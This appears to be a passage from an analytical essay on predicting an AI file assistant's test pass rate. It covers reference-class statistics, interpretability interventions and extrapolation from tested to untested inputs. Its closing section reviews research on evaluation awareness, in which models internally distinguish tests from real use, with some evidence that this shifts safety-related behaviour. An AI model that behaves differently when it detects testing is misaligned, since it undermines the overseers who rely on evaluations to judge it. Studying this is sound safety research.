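Thorn's main argument for his formula is that it gives the pass rate in a reference class narrower than either F or A. The class consists of pairs of requests, the first from F and the second from A, where the assistant either passed both or failed both.

The testers' records contain 200 × 50, or 10,000, possible pairs. The assistant passed both requests in 196 × 20, or 3,920, of them and failed both in 4 × 30, or 120. The other 5,960 pairs have mixed results, so Thorn leaves them out. The assistant passed both requests in 97% of the remaining 4,040 pairs.

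The new request belongs to both F and A, so we can pair it with itself. It will certainly have the same result as itself, so this pair belongs to Thorn's class. Every pair in the class has a first member in F and a second member in A, but neither condition is enough to put a pair in the class. Thorn therefore counts the class as narrower than both F and A. Reichenbach's preference for narrow classes then favours the 97% over both the 98% and the 40%.

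Thorn accepts that the assistant's true pass rate in the overlap could be very different from 97%. He thinks not knowing that rate is no more of an obstacle than not knowing the new request's own result, which a direct inference never requires us to know. A reliable record from the overlap would defeat the 97%, but the testers don't have one.

A referee for Thorn's paper pointed out that the same method works with triples. Suppose we take one request from F and two from A and keep the triples where all three results agree. The assistant passed all three in 78,400 triples and failed all three in 3,600, so the pass rate is 95.6%. By Thorn's test, this class is narrower than the class of pairs, so its rate should replace the 97%. With ten requests from A instead of two, the rate falls to 46%. Someone could get almost any pass rate by choosing how many requests to take from each class.

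Thorn replies that the pass rate returns to 97% in an even narrower class, the triples whose second and third requests are the same. The referee could then add a fourth request, Thorn could require it to match the others, and the exchange could continue indefinitely. Thorn ends it by limiting the number of requests in a group. Whatever the limit, the narrowest class is then one of Thorn's, with repeated requests and a 97% pass rate.

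He admits that he knows of no compelling direct argument for a limit. He argues indirectly that ordinary direct inference needs one too. If 60% of a class has some property, then among pairs from that class whose members either both have it or both lack it, 9/13 (about 69%) have it. Without a limit, even the simplest direct inference from the 60% would lead to the same endless exchange. Anyone who thinks that some direct inferences are sound therefore has a reason to accept a limit.

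But a limit of one would serve that purpose equally well. Requiring every reference class to consist of single requests would still allow ordinary direct inference, and it would rule out Thorn's pairs as well as the referee's triples. Some questions do need classes of pairs, such as whether one patient infected another, but a question about one request doesn't seem to.

The new request paired with itself may also be unlike the other 4,040 pairs, each of which contains two different requests that happened to have the same result. The new request's result depends on what happens when F's features and A's attention pattern occur together, and they don't occur together in any request in those pairs.

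### Who chose the base rate?

Thorn criticises Pollock's formula because it gives strange results when the base rate is close to 0 or 1. Suppose a property occurs in half of each class but in only 1% of all objects. Pollock's formula predicts that 99% of the objects that belong to both classes have it. Thorn adds that base rates calculated over all objects will usually be extreme. For example, only a minuscule share of the things in the universe are gun owners.

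The 99% isn't always strange. Suppose 1% of people have Bernard's disease, and half of those who test positive on either test have it. One positive result then raises the odds of disease from 1/99 to 1, a factor of 99. If the tests are unrelated, the second positive result raises the odds by the same factor, from 1 to 99, so Bernard has a 99% chance of having the disease. This is ordinary Bayesian reasoning with the same figures as Thorn's example. The base rate is meaningful here because it describes the people who might take the tests.

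Thorn's criticism is therefore much weaker when the base rate covers a sensible population. The file assistant's base rate covers 1,000 requests to an assistant, not every object in the universe. But the test designers chose those requests, and a different choice would have changed the prediction.

Pollock's prediction for the new request can change when they add requests that match neither F nor A, even though the records for F and A stay the same. If they add 1,000 easy requests of this kind and the assistant passes them all, the base rate rises to 97.5% and the prediction falls from 63% to 46%. If they instead add 1,000 hard ones and the assistant fails half of them, the base rate falls to 72.5% and the prediction rises from 63% to 93%.

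Using the base rate would be reasonable if the testers had drawn their requests at random from those that users send. Otherwise they could reweight the results to match what users send, if they know how common each kind of request is. Thorn's formula avoids this problem, but only by treating every suite as if its base rate were 50%.

Thorn accepts that the base rate can matter. Suppose there are three requests, one only in the first class, one only in the second and one in both, and the assistant passes the first two and fails the third. The pass rate is 1/2 in each class and 2/3 overall. Anyone who knows these three figures, and that the classes cover all the requests between them, can deduce that the assistant fails in the overlap. Thorn's formula would give 50%. He replies that this isn't a counterexample, because his formula is only for cases where we don't know the overlap's rate.

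### Are the two matches independent?

Pollock's 63% also depends on the assumption that, among the requests the assistant passed, having F's features makes A's attention pattern neither more nor less likely, and that the same is true among the requests it failed. The testers can check this assumption.

Of the 950 passes, 196 are in F and 20 are in A. Of the 50 failures, 4 are in F and 30 are in A. If being in F is independent of being in A, both among the passes and among the failures, then 950 × 196/950 × 20/950 ≈ 4.1 passes and 50 × 4/50 × 30/50 ≈ 2.4 failures should be in both. Passes would then be 63% of the roughly 6.5 tested requests in the overlap, which is Pollock's prediction.

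No tested requests fall in the overlap. If the independence assumption behind the 63% were true, this would happen by chance in only about one in 5,000 suites, so the assumption doesn't hold in the suite the rates came from.

Pollock gives a general argument for expecting independence. He considers every way of choosing three sets from a large universe, one for passes and two for the classes, that gives them the required rates. The share of these choices in which the overlap's pass rate is close to his formula's answer approaches 100% as the universe grows. Thorn objects that this conclusion is far too strong, because it would require us to be virtually certain that the assistant passes almost exactly 63% of requests in the overlap. Wallmann's objection to counting random groups also applies, because the testers chose F and A for what their members have in common. Pollock treats independence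 only as a default, which no longer applies when we learn that two properties are connected.

The overlap may be empty only because of how the testers wrote the suite, and users may often combine renaming jobs with long attachments. Independence could therefore hold among users' requests even though it fails in the suite. But the testers would then need the pass rates among users' requests for F, for A and overall, and they have those rates only for the suite.

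The check is least likely to succeed when the formula is most useful. If independence had held, the testers would probably have had six or seven results from the overlap to start from. The formula could still have helped them, since so few results give only a rough estimate. Without any results, they have to rely entirely on the formula, even though the lack of results is evidence against its assumption of independence.

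Sampling error adds further uncertainty. F's true pass rate could be between about 95% and 99.45%, so Pollock's prediction could be between 40% and 86%, even if the other two rates are exactly right. At the lower end, F's pass rate equals the base rate, so F has no effect and the prediction is A's 40%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Independence can also fail because both matches have the same cause. Pollock discusses a similar case. Suppose 10% of living things have hair and 10% have four legs. If these properties were independent, 1% of living things would have both. But all living things with either property are animals, and suppose animals make up 20% of living things. Then half of animals have hair and half have four legs. If the properties are independent among animals, a quarter of animals have both, which is 5% of all living things. Pollock says that once we know about the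 shared category, we should no longer assume independence among living things as a whole.

Features and attention patterns can be connected in a similar way, because active features help determine where attention heads attend. Suppose a feature that activates on long attachments also makes several heads attend to them. Two requests with long attachments could then match on both their features and their attention patterns. These matches would look like two separate pieces of evidence, although the same feature caused both.

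In the extreme case, both descriptions pick out exactly the same class, with a pass rate of 40%. The right prediction is then 40%, since the second description adds no information. But Thorn's formula gives 31% and Pollock's gives 2.3%, because each counts the same failures twice.

All the tested members of class G (matching attribution graphs) are also in F, so combining the two classes' pass rates by either formula would count some passes twice. The testers should instead choose between the two records or use shrinkage.

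Replacing F with G wouldn't be safe either if the testers used G's raw pass rate. When one rate is exactly 100%, both formulas give 100% unless the other rate is 0, so G's five passes would completely outweigh A's 30 failures. If the testers first shrink G's rate to 98.4%, as before, Thorn's formula gives 98% and Pollock's gives 68%.

Counting the tested requests that fall in both classes can help detect a shared cause. If far more than 6.5 requests had matched on both features and attention pattern, the testers should have suspected one. They would also have had enough results to use the pass rate of those requests alone.

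### Counting possible worlds

Bacchus and colleagues reach Thorn's formula with a different method, which they call random worlds. They consider every possible world consistent with what someone knows and treat these worlds as equally likely. The probability of a claim is the share of these worlds in which it's true. Since the number of individuals in the world is usually unknown but large, they use the value this share approaches as that number grows.

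They apply the method to a well-known puzzle about Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Suppose we know what share of each group are pacifists, and that Nixon is the only Quaker Republican. The method then combines the two shares with the same formula as Thorn's. If 80% of each group were pacifists, the probability that Nixon is a pacifist would be about 94%.

A small version of F and A shows why. Suppose F has 50 members and the assistant passes 49, while A has five members and the assistant passes two. The new request is the only member of both. If the assistant passes it, F's one failure could be any of the other 49 requests and A's other pass could be any of the other four, which makes 49 × 4, or 196, possible worlds. If the assistant fails it, that is F's only failure, and there are six ways to choose A's two passes from its other four members. The assistant passes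 the new request in 196 of the 202 worlds, or 97%.

The result also holds if the classes share more than one member, as long as the overlap is a very small part of each. This condition fits the file assistant better than Pollock's independence does. Based on the earlier tests, the overlap is probably less than 1.5% of F and, by the same calculation, less than 6% of A.

But the result assumes that the two rates are all we know about passing, and the testers also know the base rate and the sizes of the classes. They can keep all these figures fixed and count the worlds again, still with a very small overlap. A pass in the overlap counts towards both classes, so if the new request passes, one more request outside both classes must pass to keep the total the same. Those requests already pass at odds of 45.9, so adding a pass leaves about 45.9 times fewer ways to arrange their results. That reduces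 the odds for the new request from 32.7 to 0.71, a pass rate of 42%, the same as the logistic estimate.

The method gives no definite answer when one rate is 100% and the other is 0%, which can happen with the harmful requests Zhao and colleagues studied. Thorn's formula is also undefined in this case, because it becomes 0/0. Bacchus and colleagues interpret such rates as "almost all" and "almost none". The answer then depends on whether "almost all" is closer to 100% than "almost none" is to 0%, and it is 50% if they are equally close.

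A small overlap also doesn't show that the mechanisms are independent. In the example with the shortcuts, only 1% of each class is in the overlap, and the two rates of 99% combine to 99.99%, but the assistant fails every request that activates both mechanisms. It fails because one mechanism deletes a file that the other still needs, which the random-worlds method can't infer from the two pass rates. Bacchus and colleagues assume that people include everything they know before counting worlds. Someone who knew what the two mechanisms do could therefore rule out every world in which the assistant passes such a request, and the prediction would fall to 0%.

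## Can knowing how the mechanisms interact replace the choice of a class?

The shortcuts example suggests another way to handle conflicting matches. An evaluator could work out what each active mechanism does and how the mechanisms jointly produce the output, instead of choosing which past inputs to count.

Suppose the testers find that the file assistant decides which files to change by weighing two signals. One comes from the user's instructions, and its strength is the attention the assistant pays to them multiplied by how clearly they identify the right files. The other comes from the attachment, and its strength is the attention the assistant pays to it multiplied by how strongly it suggests other files. The assistant tends to pass when the first signal is stronger, so what matters is

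margin = (attention to instructions × clarity) − (attention to attachment × distraction).

A typical request in class F (matching features) has an attention weight of 0.6 on the instructions, a clarity of 5 and no attachment, so its margin is 3. In class A (matching attention patterns), the weights are 0.1 on the instructions and 0.7 on the attachment, so with the same clarity the margin is 0.5 − 0.7 × distraction. The assistant would tend to pass when the distraction is below about 0.7 and fail when it's higher, which could explain why class A's record is mixed.

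The new request has clear instructions like those in F and attention weights like those in A. If its forty-page attachment is an essay on tax law with a distraction of 0.3, the margin is 0.29 and the testers should lean towards a pass. If the attachment is a list of other invoices with a distraction of 4, the margin is −2.3 and they should expect a failure. They no longer have to choose between 98% and 40%, but they need to measure the distraction and have good reason to believe the formula. A formula like this, which gives the joint effect of several mechanisms, is called an interaction law.

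### Swapping one part at a time

Pass rates alone can't establish such a law. Requests with long attachments may simply be harder jobs, in which case A's low pass rate would have nothing to do with attention. To test for this, researchers intervene, changing one thing inside the model while it processes an input to see whether the behaviour changes.

To test the attention pattern, the testers could run the assistant on a request in F and record its heads' attention weights on the instructions. They would then rerun a request from A that the assistant had failed, keeping its text the same but replacing the attention weights on the instructions with the recorded ones and reducing those on the attachment so that each head's total stayed at 1. The assistant would finish the job on a copy of the files, and the testers would check the result. To test the features, they would keep the attention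 weights unchanged and swap in features from the request in F.

Suppose the testers do this with all 30 failures in A, and the assistant passes 27 of them with the attention weights swapped, 2 with the features swapped and 1 when they rerun the requests unchanged. This would be strong evidence that the attention pattern helps cause the failures. It would be better evidence than a difference between two groups' pass rates, because each request is compared with itself.

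The testers also have to decide what "holding the rest fixed" means. Freezing all the later features at their old values shows only the direct effect of the swap. If the assistant instead recomputes everything downstream, the testers see the total effect, including any effects the new attention weights have through other features they activate. The total effect is usually the one that matters for predicting behaviour.

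The same technique can imitate the untested overlap of F and A. The testers could take 40 requests from F and cut the attention to their instructions to the level found in A, moving the attention they remove to the marker at the start of the text. If the assistant still passed 36 of the 40, renaming jobs would seem to need little attention to the instructions. If it passed only 16, the 40% pass rate would be close to the 42% that the logistic model predicted without any interaction. However, these requests would have no attachment full of distracting file names, so they would imitate only part of what makes the new request unusual.

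### Why a swap can mislead

A swap may change nothing because the mechanism it altered has a backup. For example, Chen and colleagues found three edges in GPT-2 where removing any two made the model much worse. An evaluator who removed them one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

A swap that does change the behaviour can mislead too, because it may put the model into a state that no real input produces. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They then suppressed the antonym features and injected synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model switched to a synonym in each language, which suggests that it uses the same features in all three. But the researchers injected the synonym features at six times their natural strength, and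 the switch happened only at about four times or more. It's hard to know how much a result at that strength reveals about ordinary prompts.

Holding the attention pattern fixed can also hide the interaction that an evaluator is looking for. In the same experiment, the antonym features seemed to affect the answer largely by changing where attention heads read from, and Lindsey and colleagues' graphs can't represent that. The file assistant's features may also affect its attention. If the testers swapped in the features from F but kept A's attention weights, they would block any such effect and might wrongly conclude that the features do nothing.

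Some results that appear to confirm the graph are also guaranteed by the method. Lindsey and colleagues hold the altered features at their new values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects before that layer must agree with the graph. They therefore rely mostly on the model's final output.

### Three ways to look up an answer

The best example of a measured interaction law comes from a simple memory task. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave models lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and asked what one of the people loves. A model asked about Tim could find the answer by position, since Tim is in the fourth pair. It could also use a lexical mechanism, which retrieves whatever is paired with the word "Tim", or a reflexive mechanism, in which an earlier part of the model creates a pointer to the word "tea" and a later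 part follows it.

All three mechanisms lead to "tea", so you can't tell from the output which one the model used. To separate them, the researchers ran the model on a second prompt, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", with a question about Ann. They copied the activations at this prompt's last token into the run on the first prompt, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. The copied activations contain the second position, the name "Ann" and a pointer to "pie". In the first prompt's list, the second pair contains jam, Ann loves ale, and pie appears elsewhere. So the model should answer "jam" if it relies on position, "ale" if it relies on the lexical mechanism and "pie" if it relies on the reflexive one.

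"Pie" is also the right answer to the second prompt, so the researchers might have copied a finished answer instead of a pointer. To check, they changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", which doesn't appear in the first list. When they copied the activations at the layer they were studying, the model didn't answer "cod". One would expect this if the pointer had nothing to point to. When they copied the activations one layer later, after retrieval, the model answered "cod".

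They ran such tests on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in a small Gemma model, and the other two mechanisms determined many of the others. When the answer came first in its group, the model relied mostly on the reflexive mechanism, and when it came last, mostly on the lexical one. Answers that none of the three mechanisms predicted tended to be close to the position that the copied activations indicated.

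This may help explain why, in Rai and colleagues' circuit-transfer experiments, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list worked badly for the eighth. The model may use a different mixture of mechanisms at each position.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned these findings into a formula for the score of each possible answer. If *P*, *L* and *R* are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, the score of the answer in group *i* is

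score(i) = w × N(i; P, σ) + (lexical weight for L, if i = L) + (reflexive weight for R, if i = R).

The first term is a bell curve centred on *P*, with a width σ that depends on where *P* is in the list, so it also gives some support to neighbouring groups. The other two terms each support only one group.

For a list of 20 groups, the formula has 44 adjustable numbers, and *P*, *L* and *R* have 8,000 possible combinations. The researchers ran 150 interventions for each combination, averaged the model's probabilities, and fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations. They then compared its predictions with the model's probabilities on held-out combinations, using a scale where 1 means identical.

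| Prediction based on | Similarity to the small Gemma model's probabilities |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, but with position supporting only one group | 0.85 |
| The lexical and reflexive mechanisms without position | 0.67 |
| The same probability for every answer | 0.50 |
| Position alone, supporting only one group | 0.44 |

An evaluator who had matched inputs only by position, which researchers had thought was the main mechanism, would therefore have done worse than one who treated every answer as equally likely. The formula gives each of the three kinds of match a weight, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose among them.

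The score of 0.95 is for average probabilities, which are easier to predict than the answer to a single prompt. The held-out combinations also weren't very new. If the researchers held them out at random, about 14 of the 20 combinations that share any given *P* and *L* were used for fitting. The file assistant's testers, in contrast, have never seen F's features together with A's attention pattern. In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms point to the same group, so the researchers had to create the conflicts whose outcomes the formula predicts.

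### Two routes to one sum

Addition is an example where two mechanisms match different sets of inputs and both are needed. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, one pathway estimates that the answer is near 92, another determines that it ends in 5, and the model combines the two results to get 95. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* describes a similar split, in which MLP layers mainly approximate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly compute properties such as whether it is odd or even.

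The sum 36 + 59 should share its last-digit pathway with 16 + 29 and its rough-size pathway with 35 + 61. If only one pathway was reliable, the model's accuracy on either kind of sum would be a poor guide to 36 + 59, even if an evaluator had tested many of each. It would be more useful to know how the model combines the two results. If it simply picks the number nearest its estimate that has the right last digit, an estimate of 92 leads to 95, but an estimate of 89 leads to 85. Under this rule, the estimate can be wrong by up to four without changing the answer.

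The model's explanation of how it did the sum doesn't reveal any of this. It instead described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

The last-digit features also work outside ordinary arithmetic problems. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The year is the volume number plus 1959, so the model had to add 36 and 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature also adds last digits in citations.

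But the same features can have different effects when more steps follow. In the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards "9", as they would if the problem ended there. Other features indicate that a multiplication follows, and the model uses the 9 as an intermediate result to reach 27. A law learned only from plain sums would wrongly predict 9, even though the addition features were working properly.

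These are also successes selected from a larger set of attempts. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### When bad mechanisms outvote good ones

A model can contain a mechanism that gives the right answer and still get the answer wrong. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied this with a simple coding task, closing the right number of brackets. The seven models they tested, from GPT-2 Small to three with about 7 billion parameters, were always right when the task needed one or two brackets. Most did badly with three or four, and GPT-2 XL got every one of those prompts wrong.

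The researchers looked at attention heads and neurons whose output feeds directly into the score for the next token, and checked which number of brackets each one promoted. Most were accurate for only one number of brackets. A few worked more generally, and one head in CodeLlama-7b was right almost 100% of the time, while the full model averaged 96%. Many components also promoted wrong answers along with the right one. For example, a neuron that correctly promoted four brackets also promoted three, because its fixed output weights raised the scores of both.

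The researchers multiplied the output of the best reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2 to test whether the unreliable heads were outweighing them. Strengthening just ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on three and four brackets from 0% to about 100%. To see how this could happen, suppose the reliable heads give the right answer a lead of 3 and the unreliable heads take away 4. The right answer then trails by 1, but multiplying the reliable heads' output by 1.5 would put it ahead by 0.5.

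This is a serious problem for predicting behaviour from matches. An evaluator who sees that the heads responsible for the right answer in easy cases are also active in a hard one can't conclude from that alone that the model will succeed. The evaluator also needs to know what else is active and how strong it is. An interaction law includes this information, but a record of past passes on inputs that share the reliable heads doesn't.

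The experiment also shows that such mechanisms can be redundant. In Pythia-6.9b, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads was enough for nearly perfect accuracy. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening ten well-chosen heads raised accuracy on the four-bracket task to about 100%, but also strengthening five heads that did earlier steps of the computation lowered it to 4%.

Rai and colleagues assume that the model adds up the contributions of its parts, and they acknowledge that this could miss mechanisms that suppress others. The prompts also all came from the same few templates, with only a three-digit number changing. The gains were smaller on arithmetic, which varies more. Pythia-6.9b improved from 14% to 35% on multiplication, but GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition. These results suggest that adding up contributions may not fully explain how these models work.

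### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

These studies explain behaviour by intervening, but an evaluator wants to predict it on inputs that differ from the tested ones. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers were correct. They used five tasks and made each one unfamiliar in two ways, for instance by translating the names in a sentence or adding distracting text.

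One task asks whether an item's price lies between two others. The model needs to compare the price with both limits, and earlier research had found where it represents such intermediate results. Huang and colleagues' main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model still computes them. Suppose the researchers have studied the model only with prices in dollars, and it then answers a question with prices in lira. They copy the activations that represent an intermediate result from the lira question into several dollar questions that the model answered correctly. If the answers to those questions change as they should, the model probably computed the intermediate result correctly, and the researchers predict that its lira answer was right.

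They compared this with the model's confidence in its output, and with probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. The table gives each method's AUROC, using the best version where the researchers tried several. Guessing would again score 50%.

| Change from the familiar inputs | Model's confidence | Probe on the last token | Counterfactual simulation |
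|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 63% | 63% | 86% |
| Names in another language | 77% | 61% | 99.7% |
| Distracting text in multiple-choice questions | 77% | 69% | 81% |
| Rephrased instructions | 74% | 65% | 77% |

Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings. On familiar price questions, the probe scored 95.5% and counterfactual simulation scored 91%. An evaluator who chose between them using those scores would have picked the probe, which fell to 63% when the currency changed.

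Finding a causally important part of the model wasn't enough by itself. When the researchers trained an ordinary probe on the activations that represent the intermediate results, its score on the price task also fell, from 95.5% to 69%. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly.

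The results are encouraging, but the method would be hard to apply to the file assistant because it requires a correct account of the steps in the task, and nobody has one for tidying files. For the multiple-choice questions, which cover subjects from law to algebra, Huang and colleagues had only an account of the format. On familiar questions of this kind, the model's confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation (81% against 78.5%). Counterfactual simulation also starts from an answer the model has already given. This is fine for deciding whether to trust an answer, but for the file assistant it would mean waiting until the files had changed.

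### The extrapolator's circle

Predicting from mechanisms also faces a more general objection. To apply an interaction law to a new input, an evaluator has to know that the mechanisms work the same way on it as on the tested inputs. But learning this seems to require studying the new input so thoroughly that the tested ones become unnecessary.

The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries*, which is mainly about biology and social science. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, illustrates it with a causal chain. Suppose that in one population X causes Z and Z causes Y, and we want to know whether X also causes Y in a second population. We could check whether X causes Z and Z causes Y there, but those checks would answer our question without the first population.

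Steel replies that partial information about the new case is often enough. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott summarises Steel's main example. Aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould, cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to them have more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Researchers couldn't ethically feed people aflatoxins to find out, so to predict the effect on humans they had to choose between two classes of animal with different results.

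They settled it by comparing the steps through which aflatoxins affect the body. Mice, rats and humans were similar in the first phase of metabolism, but in the second, only mice detoxified the poison very effectively. Experiments on cells also found the same kind of genetic damage in rats and humans. The rat was therefore the better guide. Steel calls this method comparative process tracing. It requires checking only the steps where the cases are likely to differ in ways that matter. The most useful steps to compare come late in the process, at a bottleneck that any effect has to pass through, because an earlier difference will matter only if it shows up there.

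The file assistant's testers could do something similar. They might find that runs in F and A diverge when the assistant lists the files it will change. They could then run the new request up to that point, before the assistant changes any files, and check whether the list looks like those from the runs it passed or those from the runs it failed. This would be much less work than tracing the whole run and would use the records of both classes.

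Khosrowi doubts that the method works for most predictions. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed and some had developed cancer, and the question was whether the exposure had caused the cancer. He calls this attributive extrapolation. Someone planning a new policy usually has to do predictive extrapolation, before the policy or its effects have occurred in the target population. The later steps haven't happened either, so there is nothing at the bottleneck to compare.

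This objection is weaker for a single request to an assistant, because the testers can start the run on a copy of the files and stop it partway. It is stronger when they want to predict behaviour on a whole kind of request they have no examples of. Even with a single request, there may be no good bottleneck. An assistant that takes hundreds of steps may revise its list of files after reading each one, so a good list at the start doesn't guarantee a good one at the end.

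A comparison at one stage can also mislead if the same factor has different effects in different settings. Khosrowi gives the example of extra tuition, which may help students in one school but hurt them in another where classmates stigmatise those who need it. Measuring how much tuition each school provides wouldn't reveal this. Likewise, the testers could measure the distraction in the new request's attachment correctly and still get the margin wrong, if distraction affects the margin more in renaming jobs than elsewhere.

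Trott finds Steel's account of the problem convincing and concludes that sound extrapolation is extremely difficult and that much of what scientists do is probably premature. He also points out a weakness in the aflatoxin evidence, which compared human cells in a dish with rat cells in living animals. Tests on altered activations may have a similar weakness when evaluators use them to predict behaviour on ordinary requests.

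### Does the problem shrink or only move?

Researchers estimate an interaction law from tested inputs, and they have to decide which inputs it covers. Those inputs form another reference class, whose members are supposed to be alike in how their mechanisms combine.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiments show how the boundaries of such a class can matter. They put irrelevant sentences between the items in their lists, and the mixture of mechanisms stayed much the same even when the text was ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise. At 10,000 tokens of filler, there was almost no positional information for the first half of the list, apart from its first group. An evaluator who fitted the formula to short lists would have the wrong weights for lists with this much filler. A law fitted to short requests could likewise be wrong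 for a request with a forty-page attachment.

The testers also have to convert the margin in the file assistant's law into a probability. Suppose the new request has a margin of 0.29. The testers would estimate how often the assistant passes at that margin from tested requests with similar margins. If the assistant had passed 48 of the 60 tested requests with margins between 0 and 0.5, they would predict an 80% chance that it passes the new request. They would be using direct inference again, with a class defined by the margin instead of by features or attention.

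Still, this problem is easier than the original one. Requests from F, A and elsewhere can all belong to the new class, so the testers have records to use even though no tested request has both F's features and A's attention pattern. The margin is also a single number, so two classes based on it can't conflict the way F and A do. If the law is right, it already accounts for everything that matters about the features and the attention pattern.

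The testers could not check the logistic model's assumption about how features and attention combine, but they can test an interaction law by swapping attention weights and features, and by checking whether the intermediate results match its predictions. A law that passes these tests deserves more trust than an average of two pass rates or a formula that multiplies their odds.

But all the swaps would be on requests from F or A, and the law could still fail on a request that actually combines a renaming job with a long attachment. The assistant might have a mechanism that becomes active only on such requests, as with the shortcuts, and a law without a term for that mechanism would predict a pass with a comfortable margin.

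## What can further testing settle, and what should be concluded until then?

Testing the assistant on renaming jobs with long attachments is the most direct way to find out how it handles them. Reichenbach advised studying cases that belong to both groups, and neither a combined estimate nor an experiment on altered activations fully replaces testing those cases.

The testers could write 100 renaming requests with long attachments and run the assistant on each up to the first token. They would keep the requests that match the new one in both features and attention pattern, using their existing thresholds for class F (matching features) and class A (matching attention patterns). Some requests will fail, because a request can mention renaming and include a long attachment without producing the same internals. The assistant would finish the remaining requests on copies of the files, and the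 testers would count every result.

If the company cares about only one request and can easily check the outcome, the testers can run that request on a copy of the model instead.

### How many tests are enough?

It takes very few tests to find out whether the overlap behaves like F or like A. If the true pass rate is 98%, the assistant will pass at least eight of ten requests 99.9% of the time. If it's 40%, this will happen about 1% of the time.

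Showing that failures are rare takes more tests. If the assistant fails a share *p* of requests in the overlap, the chance that it passes *n* in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 5%, it would pass 59 in a row only 4.8% of the time, so 59 straight passes give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 straight passes.

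| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The company wants at least a 90% chance of passing, so 29 clean tests would be enough for its purposes.

These figures hold only if the testers choose the number of tests beforehand. Suppose they run 59 requests, find a failure, and run another 59 without fixing anything. If the true failure rate is 5%, five such attempts give them a 22% chance of getting at least one batch with no failures.

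The test requests also have to vary as much as the requests on which the testers want to predict the model's behaviour. If the testers write one request and change only the folder's name 58 times, they have tested little more than one request.

### Are written requests like real ones?

Written tests can match real requests on features and attention and still differ in something that affects how often the assistant passes. Suppose the assistant always passes when the attachment is unrelated to the folder, but fails half the time when the attachment is a list of file names. It will pass about 95% of the written requests if a tenth of them have such a list, but only 75% of users' requests if half of them do.

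The testers could look for real requests instead. If users' requests resembled the original suite, fewer than about 0.3% would fall in the overlap, so the testers would have to search at least about 20,000 to find 59. The search would take little compute, since the assistant only has to produce one token for each request. Users may also combine renaming with attachments more often than the testers did.

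OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes a similar move away from written tests. Developers usually evaluate a model before release on a mix of synthetic prompts, handwritten prompts and difficult prompts picked from real use. OpenAI instead has a candidate model continue real conversations and uses its responses to estimate how often it will misbehave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tests this method on four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made their predictions before they saw the outcomes. The estimates were informative and better than those from real conversations chosen for their difficulty.

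The method is harder to apply to an assistant that uses tools. When the model acts differently than it did in the original conversation, someone has to work out what the tool would have returned, and the researchers call making these results realistic a central challenge. The file assistant's testers would have this problem if they had kept users' requests but not the users' folders.

### Could all the tests share something that real use lacks?

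The assistant might also represent, somewhere in its activations, that it's being tested. Every tested request would then have an internal property that real requests lack. The testers couldn't tell whether the property matters by comparing tested requests with and without it, because all of them would have it. Writing another 299 requests wouldn't help if those all had it too.

There is good evidence that models represent the difference between tests and real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that simple probes could separate prompts from the two, and warned that benchmark results may be a poor guide to real behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the same separation in all the models it examined, whatever their size or architecture. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covered 35 open models. Its best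 probe had an AUROC of 86%, and the signal was usually strongest before the middle of the network.

The evidence that the test signal changes behaviour is more mixed. In the study of 35 models, adding the signal to the activations of three of them barely changed their behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which strengthening or weakening the signal shifted safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the shift depended on the model. OpenAI has written that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced some alignment evaluation results. Anthropic reported in its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

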